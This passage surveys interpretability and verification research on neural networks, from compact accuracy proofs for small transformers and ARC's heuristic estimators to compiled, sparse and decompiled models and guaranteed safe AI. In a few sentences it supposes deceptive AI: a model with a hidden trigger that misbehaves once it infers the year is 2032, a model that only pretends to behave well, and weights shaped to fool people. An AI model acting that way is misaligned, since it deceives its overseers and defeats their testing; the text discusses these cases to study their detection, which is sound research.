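Their specification was "return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63". They trained 151 small transformers on it, each with a single attention component and no MLP, and with a different random seed. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. Since they made some mistakes, Gross and colleagues set out to prove a lower limit b on accuracy:

share of all inputs that the network answers correctly ≥ b.

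There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and adding a fifth number to the list would multiply that by 64. A brute-force proof runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% requires no computation.

To find something in between, the researchers studied one of the networks closely. Its attention component gives each number in the list a weight and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1, and the number's place in the list hardly matters. For the list 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 gets about 53% of the weight, more than the three 39s combined. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in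 about 0.01% of lists.

With this knowledge, the researchers no longer had to check every combination of four numbers. It was enough to check lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and to allow for the worst possible order. Other proofs used more of the mechanism and were shorter still:

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
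|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Up to three different numbers ("cubic") | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Shorter ("sub-cubic") | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column measures how much a proof leaves unexplained. Brute force treats the network as an arbitrary table with 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, so it leaves 2³⁰ numbers unexplained. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

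Each proof consists of a program that calculates b from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that the result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee, only a weak one. For the same reason, the researchers could interpret one network and run the same programs on the others, including 604 more that they trained on lists of various lengths. They compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism. At a given length, more faithful explanations seemed to give tighter limits.

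The specification, "Return the largest number", determines what counts as a correct answer, and so what b measures. It doesn't imply that attention grows 3.4-fold with each step. That is part of the explanation, which the researchers had to find by studying the network. The proof tests whether the explanation is enough to guarantee the specified behaviour.

### Small errors that add up

The shortest proofs guarantee much lower accuracy than the networks achieve, because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer scores 0.5 higher than the next-best answer, and the explanation omits ten small effects that can each raise or lower this lead by up to 0.1. In the worst case, they lower it by 1, so a proof based only on these limits can't guarantee the right answer. But if the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the total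 change is typically about 0.2.

Gross and colleagues call such leftovers structureless errors and regard their accumulation as a key obstacle. Their networks have a direct path from input to output that bypasses attention and contributes almost nothing to the answer. One of their short proofs bounds this path's effect fairly carefully and guarantees 63.3% accuracy. A version that bounds the effect using only the overall size of the path's weights guarantees 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

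Two follow-ups applied the method to tasks already studied in detail. In the dispute over S₅, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned their explanation of the networks into a proof that took about a third as long as brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. A weak guarantee is harder to interpret than a strong one, because the fault may lie in either the explanation or the method used to bound its errors.

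*Modular addition without black-boxes* describes the hidden units in the "double the angle" step of the Pizza algorithm as thin rectangles whose areas add up to approximately the area under a curve. There are standard ways to bound the error of such approximations, so this description makes it possible to bound the layer's behaviour without checking every input.

### Circuits with guarantees

One can also ask for a proof that an explanation matches the network. A circuit that passes a test on a sample of inputs may fail on others very close to them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to cover a whole region instead. Let f_G be the network and f_C the circuit, with all other activations held at fixed values. The circuit is *input-robust* on a region Z if

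for every input z in Z, ‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ.

Verifiers normally examine one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the network and the circuit into a single larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs.

A researcher might propose a circuit for the faulty network, y + ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(x − y − 100), that leaves out the second unit by holding it at zero. For inputs between 0 and 100, a verifier can prove that the circuit and the network agree exactly. For inputs between 0 and 300, it would return a counterexample that would lead the researcher to the second unit, such as x = 250 and y = 100, where the circuit gives 250 and the network gives 200.

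The fixed values are a weak point, because an activation may never be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, *patching robustness*. It requires the circuit's output on chosen reference inputs to stay within δ of the network's when the other activations take any values that inputs in Z can produce. The proposed circuit meets this requirement for inputs between 0 and 100, where the second unit is always zero, but not for inputs between 0 and 300. For x = 5 and y = 3, the network returns 5, but the output becomes −95 when the second unit is set to 100, its value for x = 250 and y = 50.

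A circuit should also be small, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with six components that each compute something from two bits, x₁ and x₂. The network combines them with exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The x₁ terms cancel, and the output is always x₂. Four different circuits reproduce it and are minimal in increasingly strict senses:

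| Circuit | Sense in which it is minimal |
|---|---|
| v₁ to v₅ | Removing at least one particular component breaks it |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing any single component breaks it |
| v₂, v₄ | Removing any component or group of components breaks it |
| v₁ | No smaller circuit works |

Stricter senses take more checks to establish. With |G| components, a binary search needs about log |G| checks to establish the weakest sense, while a procedure for the next strictest can need |G|² checks. Each check may require a difficult proof.

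Hadad and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to test their algorithms on vision networks that are standard in verification research. Their circuits came with proofs of robustness, whereas even tiny changes could make circuits found by sampling disagree with the network. These proofs compare a circuit with the network, not the network with its specification, but they can be combined with a proof that the circuit meets the specification. For example, if a circuit always returns the larger of two numbers and stays within δ of the network throughout a region, the network's output there is within δ of the larger number.

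### Estimates instead of proofs

The nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the work on compact proofs but doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because a proof must rule out every way parts of a network might interact, and it is often hard to prove that there is no pattern. For example, nearly everyone expects that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but nobody has proved it.

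ARC proposes *heuristic explanations*, which assume there is no pattern until someone points one out. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives each digit an estimated probability of one tenth. If someone discovers a pattern in the digits, the estimate has to change, whereas a correct proof would stay correct. In the example with ten small effects, a heuristic explanation would use the typical total of 0.2 instead of the worst case of 1.

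Interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they trace a circuit from early curve detectors to later ones, they assume without proof that no other unit cancels the signal. ARC also produced a heuristic explanation for the network that returns the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proof's bounds. Unlike a proven lower bound, though, an estimate can be higher than the true accuracy.

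### Surprise accounting

A heuristic explanation can't be judged by whether it is a valid proof, so ARC measures how much surprise it removes. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, which makes a coin landing heads worth 1 bit. The total is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left once one has the explanation.

The explanation adds a bit whenever it relies on something that could equally well have turned out the other way.

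Consider the logical circuit

(a AND b) OR (NOT a OR NOT b).

The circuit outputs TRUE for all four combinations of a and b, because its second half is the negation of its first. ARC uses a larger circuit of the same kind, with eight inputs in total and seven gates in each half. That circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations, which would be very surprising if its gates were chosen at random.

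| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is OR, which gives TRUE for ¾ of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The pattern of NOT gates is almost no use on its own, but together with the pattern of AND and OR gates it shows that one half is the negation of the other. This explanation accounts for all 256 outputs and takes 23 bits. In the small circuit, the same explanation would take 5 bits, one more than listing the four outputs, so the list would be the better explanation. Likewise, a table of answers may be the best explanation of a network that has only memorised them.

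ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies this accounting to trained networks and counts a network as fully understood if the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. The smallest example has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, is meant to report the position of the second-largest, and is wrong about once in 13,000 times. In the explanation, checking 14 facts about the weights and 4 comparisons accounts for 18 bits, and establishing that two pairs of coefficients are almost equal takes about 22 more. Training plausibly had to get all 40 bits right, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

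### The matching sampling principle

ARC now compares its estimates with those from sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that an estimate based on an explanation can always do at least as well as sampling. It calls this conjecture the *matching sampling principle*.

Let M be an architecture, θ its weights, x a random input and c a randomly chosen question about the network. The principle says that for every M there is an estimator 𝔾, and for every θ an explanation π at most a constant number of times longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

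1. 𝔾 takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its average squared error is no larger than that of sampling:

   E_c[(𝔾(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

3. 𝔾 is mechanistic.

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much the output varies between inputs. The right-hand side of the inequality is the average squared error from 1/ε² random runs. If there were only one question c, π could simply contain the answer. Varying c prevents this because π is too short to list the answers to all possible questions.

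The third condition has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces its result from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, analysis of its structure so far suggests an average output of 0, and someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2ⁿ unless π gives a reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

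An explanation is most valuable for rare events. In ARC's example, a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in all, and multiply the three estimates to get 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see the disaster once.

ARC expects the explanation π to be a formal object that an algorithm would use to calculate the estimate. It could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but the estimate can still be useful. If a network that plays chess stopped trying to win in some situations, a good estimator would give it a lower chance of winning there, though the explanation would contain nothing about "trying".

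An explanation must also be findable to be useful, so a second version of the principle requires an algorithm that builds π while the network trains, in about the same time as training. This is derivation with added premises, since the explanation depends on a record of how the weights came about. ARC researcher Mike Winer gives a reason to expect that this record is necessary in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing beyond its input–output behaviour. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them after training would be hopeless.

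### Estimates for random networks

The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. A simple example of the method calculates the average output of network A, y + ReLU(x − y), when x and y are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The difference x − y is then normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so its ReLU averages 1/√π. Since y averages 0, the average output is also 1/√π, or about 0.564. This one-line calculation requires no runs of the network, while the average of 100 random runs would typically be off by about 0.08.

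In a deeper network, the activations after the first ReLU layer are no longer normally distributed. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track the activations' *cumulants* from layer to layer. The lowest cumulants are means, variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. Tracking cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer gives a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

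For a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, the best algorithm is provably faster than sampling by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the tests used ReLU. With 256 units per layer, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to order four. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

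The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated how often an output passed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs. The relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695, where that many random samples would usually include no cases.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes related methods for other random problems, such as estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula. ARC also set up a contest to improve its estimators for random networks. The second phase, which closed in October 2026, used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

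### Trained networks

Random networks have no specification to meet, so success with them is only a first step. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training adjusts the weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that keeps only the low-order ones would miss them. ARC hopes to use the explanation to identify which high-order cumulants to track. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

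ARC more or less understands an AlgZoo network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. The larger network is meant to give the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, and it is right 95.3% of the time. Several of its 16 hidden units follow a recognisable plan. One holds roughly the largest number so far, and others hold the largest number with one position left out. These help because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. ARC extended the plan into a hand-built network with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's units to it. Nor could ARC use what it knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

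Language models are harder still. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. The rare event was the model's top prediction being a particular word fragment, such as "tree". The researchers chose fragments that were the top prediction for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and allowed each method about as much computation as running the model 100,000 times.

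The best method that used the model's internals splits each recorded final activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. If the two parts are treated as independent, a thousand runs give a million artificial cases. This method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects the estimate for this. Importance sampling uses gradients but needs no explanation of the network. The result is only limited evidence against explanation-based methods in general, because the internal method used only the model's last hidden layer.

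Hilton argues that methods that search for inputs could still fail in the most important cases. Suppose a model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers would need to write documents convincing enough to trigger that inference, whereas someone who understood the model's internals might find the check for the year directly.

### The agenda in 2026 and its critics

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC that year, says that its plan depends on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gives less than an even chance. He estimates a 10% chance or so that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is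 a good chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

One objection is that an explanation has to accept some facts about what a network learned without explaining them. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network explains why the text was like that. But if an explanation can also simply accept that "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to", it would not help detect a model that only pretends to behave well. Winer replies that the two cases differ because training may have shaped the model's weights to fool people, while nobody optimised the data-generating process to do so, and that samples can therefore establish facts about the data as long as the analysis of the model is mechanistic. Winer adds that ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

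A commenter on *Returning to ARC* makes the more basic objection that a network's weights determine what it computes, but not which differences in that computation matter to people. Whether an assistant acted as its user intended depends on the request, the purpose behind it and its effects on others, and much of this lies outside the network. So even a complete explanation would have to be combined with a standard from outside the network.

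ARC's plan does include such a standard. Winer says the plan needs, among other things, a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world. He acknowledges that no concise set of rules captures morality well, and he considers this function the most neglected part of the agenda.

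## Can a network be built so that its explanation follows from its specification?

The explanations described so far came from studying networks during or after training. Developers can also design part of the mechanism before training. The more of it they design, the more of the explanation they know without inspecting the network. But this also leaves less for training to find, and developers usually train a network because they can't write the algorithm themselves.

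### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) present Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 so that each operation corresponds to something a transformer can do. An operation on each symbol separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that combines several positions becomes attention.

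Take the specification "at each position, give the fraction of the symbols so far that are x". This RASP program meets it:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with 1 and every other symbol with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1, and the compiled network works as follows:

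| Symbol | Attention to x, a, c, x | Average of the marks |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| a | ½, ½, 0, 0 | ½ |
| c | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | ⅓ |
| x | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ½ |

Tracr produces this pattern with weights that give each selected position a score of 100 and every other position a score of 0. A position's share of attention is proportional to e raised to its score. At c, three positions score 100 and get a third of the attention each. The last x scores 0, so its share is smaller by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. A marker at the start of every input scores 50, so it gets practically no attention unless the program selects no positions.

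A person chose the algorithm this network runs, so nobody has to discover how it works. The program provides a level of abstraction between the specification and the weights, which a trained network lacks. But the explanation follows from the program rather than the specification, because other programs would meet the same specification.

Compilation is also limited to tasks that somebody can write a program for, and nobody can write one for finding pedestrians. RASP restricts programs further, because a position is either selected or not, and a program gives definite answers whereas a language model gives probabilities. Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

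Even a little training can make a compiled network depart from its program. Compiled networks are wasteful because each variable gets its own part of the residual stream, so Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress the stream into fewer dimensions. They froze all the other weights and trained the compression to match the original network's activations at every layer. The x-counting network needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions. A network that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its activations no longer matched the original's (the average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), so the program no longer described it exactly. The original used a separate dimension for each position in the sorted list, whereas the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number.

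### Training a network to match an algorithm

Interchange interventions, which swap an internal value between two runs, can test whether a network follows an algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, use the same swaps to train it. Their method, *interchange intervention training*, minimises

sum over all pairs of inputs of the difference between the network's output after a swap and the algorithm's output after the matching swap.

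If the sum is zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Their smallest example has to return "true" when x and y are both 1. It has two units,

u = 0.45x + 0.05y and v = 0.05x + 0.5y,

and returns "true" if u + v is more than 1. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. The intended algorithm stores x in one variable and y in another, and then checks both. Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 0, y = 1 but takes u from a run on x = 1, y = 0. The algorithm now has two ones and returns "true", but the network has 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and returns "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%. A single training update corrected all six without changing the network's ordinary answers.

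This training need not reduce accuracy, and it can help on unfamiliar inputs. In one task, the network sees four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top left digit determines which of the other three it should report. The training pictures never had certain digits in certain places, and the test pictures did:

| Training method | Accuracy on test pictures | IIA on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
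| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Same, without swaps between places in the grid | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Ordinary, with extra pictures made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |

The third row suggests that the improvement came mostly from swaps between places, which taught the network to treat a digit the same way wherever it appeared. Swapping the pictures themselves worked nearly as well. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, training on extra examples produced perfect answers but a low IIA, and only interchange training achieved nearly 100% on both accuracy and IIA. Interchange training did much worse on a navigation task, where even combined with another training method it gave the right sequence of moves in only 14.7% of cases that required a new direction.

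A high IIA also doesn't show whether the rest of the network affects the output. Suppose the algorithm returns 3x + 2, and a network computes u + v − w + 2 with u = 3x and v = w = x. Swapping u always has the predicted effect, so training on that swap corrects nothing. Yet v and w also affect the output, but their effects cancel when nobody intervenes on them.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found this kind of problem in practice. In networks trained with the original method, components that were supposed to have no role often affected the output. They therefore penalised any change in the output when one of these components is swapped, which would catch v and w. With the penalty, the output depended almost entirely on the imposed circuit. Setting the other components to zero still changed some answers. Gupta and colleagues concede that this may mean the circuits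 are not entirely true, although many researchers consider that intervention unreliable.

### Fixing the language or the vocabulary

Developers who don't know the right algorithm can still restrict the network to algorithms they could read, as Friedman and colleagues did in 2023 with *Transformer Programs*. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes these as transformers that researchers can train with ordinary gradient methods and then translate into readable programs. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the constraints allow only weights that correspond to a valid RASP program. Each variable takes values from a fixed list, and attention is all or nothing.

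Training determines the network's program, within a language the developers choose. They can then read the exact mechanism from the trained network, but they couldn't have predicted it from the specification. Restricting the network to this language also rules out computations that need graded attention, such as weighing three weak clues against one strong one in a single step.

In a *concept bottleneck model*, people choose in advance which concepts one layer represents. To identify a bird, for example, a network might first estimate whether it has a long beak, red wings and other features that people have labelled, and then choose a species from those estimates alone. The choice of species is easy to explain, but the step from pixels to "long beak" is as opaque as in an ordinary network.

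The network may also use the labels in unintended ways. If "long beak" can be any number between 0 and 1, training could make it 0.81 for birds with spotted tails and 0.82 for the rest. The final step could then use this difference to choose the species by tail, although no concept in the layer represents tails. Rounding each estimate to 0 or 1 would prevent this but also discard the network's uncertainty about the beak.

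### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train language models on Python code without fixing an algorithm or a vocabulary. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each unit has few connections to trace.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did it well when the rest of the network was frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predict text equally well.

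The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early unit is positive for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes.

Another task is to close a list of numbers with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. A direct way to meet this specification is to count the brackets that are still open. The model instead averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. After 10 symbols, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list averages 0.1. After 40 symbols, the nested list averages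 only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model makes this mistake on long nested lists, as do dense models of similar ability. The explanation led them to a violation of the specification that tests on short lists would have missed.

At a given size, sparser models predict text less well, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They are still difficult to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models. A note on the same work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, treats the need to train special models as a drawback worth accepting for clean circuits.

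One way to avoid this drawback is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When researchers changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

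Finding these circuits also depended on having a task in mind. The components that handle quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so one might find these components without knowing the task. The bracket circuit has more than 1,000 further connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without task-specific examples.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to interpret weights without reference to particular tasks. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for where the predictions changed, and tested the rule on new text. By their strictest measure, they found reliable rules for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training helps,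 but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### Small circuits that mislead

A circuit can be small and readable without being what the model uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the smaller circuits in two-layer models trained on simple stories. But the same search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, while the corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10.

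Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people had opposite genders in all the examples used for the search, so a circuit could choose the pronoun that matched the first name or the one that didn't match the second. Drori ran the search 100 times, and many of the successful runs found only a circuit that used the second name, which fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it must have been doing something else.

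Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. The search optimises for a small set of nodes that still gives good answers, and it can find one by removing parts of the model until the remainder happens to work. Drori set removed nodes to zero, which may have made this problem worse than replacing them with average values, as Gao and colleagues did. In either case, people still need to test their interpretations of a network that has been made easier to read.

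### Extracting a program after training

Researchers can also train a network normally and then extract a program from it. Michaud and colleagues (2024) introduced MIPS, which turns small trained networks into Python code. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues do this for small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). They first rewrite the whole network as a program in a version of RASP. The rewriting is exact if the step that rescales the activations can be replaced by a linear one. They then delete or simplify as much of the program as they can without changing many of its answers.

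For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, the first program had 16,201,616 lines, which the researchers reduced to three. The short program calculates what fraction of the string each letter makes up and returns the letter with the largest fraction. For "abac" the fractions are ½ for a and ¼ each for b and c, so it returns a.

Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested whether the networks could handle inputs of up to 150. Among the tasks where a network handled the longer inputs, they recovered programs for all eight algorithmic tasks and for 9 of the 14 tasks about formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). They recovered none for the six tasks where no network handled the longer inputs.

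A network that copes with longer inputs probably contains a short program, but this behaviour doesn't determine which one. The researchers extracted two different programs from different networks for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring letters repeats.

Developers could verify an extracted program like any other code and run it in place of the network. If they keep running the network, the proof doesn't cover inputs on which the program and the network disagree, which could be as many as one in ten. Some of the programs also contain tables of numbers that a person has to interpret. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, though such programs might describe parts of one.

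### Networks with known circuits as benchmarks

Researchers can test an interpretability method on networks whose mechanism they already know. The test is informative only if these networks resemble trained ones, and Tracr's networks are a poor match. Most of their weights are zero and each variable is stored separately, which a method may exploit. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover RASP programs from compiled weights. It reproduced over 30% of programs exactly, and over 70% of the programs it produced behaved the same as the originals, but the researchers attribute this success partly to the simple form of the weights.

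The algorithms can differ too. Tracr's example sorting program counts how many numbers are smaller than each number and uses that count as the number's position. The sorting network that Huang and colleagues decompiled looks for the smallest number larger than the one it has just written, which suits a network that writes its answer one number at a time. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that Weiss and colleagues had compared attention in RASP programs and trained transformers and found that their similarity varied. For reversing a string, the patterns matched only partly.

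Gupta and colleagues built more realistic test cases by using their added penalty to train new transformers to match compiled programs. The weights of these networks are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks, and ACDC, a popular method for finding circuits, behaves more similarly on the two kinds of network. On this benchmark, ACDC found the known circuits significantly better than subnetwork probing did, whereas the two methods had looked about equally good in earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand.

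These networks are still tiny, and each carries out only one algorithm, while a language model carries out many. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers a model trained on children's stories as a testbed with known structure, but the model has only five layers and a limited range of concepts. Imposing a chosen program reliably is also hard. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues tried to add 30 new cases to the benchmark using the same training method, and kept only the 8 that passed their check.

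A method that fails on such networks probably can't be trusted on larger ones, but Lindner and colleagues call success "a minimum bar". Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Developers might not need a readable network if they can build a safe system around an unreadable one. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this approach in 2024 and called it *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which has to prove that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

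The parts resemble the inputs to ordinary formal verification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists these inputs as a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove, and explains why each is hard to supply for AI.

The environment is hard to model because it may be impossible even to list everything that matters in rush-hour traffic. The usual remedy, a model that includes more behaviour than can really occur, would produce so many false alarms in traffic that verification would be useless. Seshia and colleagues suggest that a system should instead identify the assumptions under which it is safe and monitor them while it runs. For the car in the crosswind, a monitor could warn when the wind shifts by more than the proof allows. The warning helps only if the car can still respond safely, for example by slowing down.

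One proposal is to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than the network. For a car, "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state, whereas nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. The requirement then needs no definition of a pedestrian, though the proof still has to assume something about how reliably the car's sensors detect objects. The proposal works less well for assistants, because the Model Spec already describes an assistant's behaviour as a whole and is still too informal for a proof.

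The third difficulty is scale, because language models are far larger than the networks verifiers can handle. Instead of verifying the network, a developer could check each action it proposes against the world model and block any the verifier can't prove safe. That makes the proof easier, but the system may block many harmless actions, and the guarantee is still only as good as the world model and the specification.

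Even then, if the verifier blocked a dangerous manoeuvre, developers would have to look inside the network to find out why it had proposed the manoeuvre and whether it would do so again.
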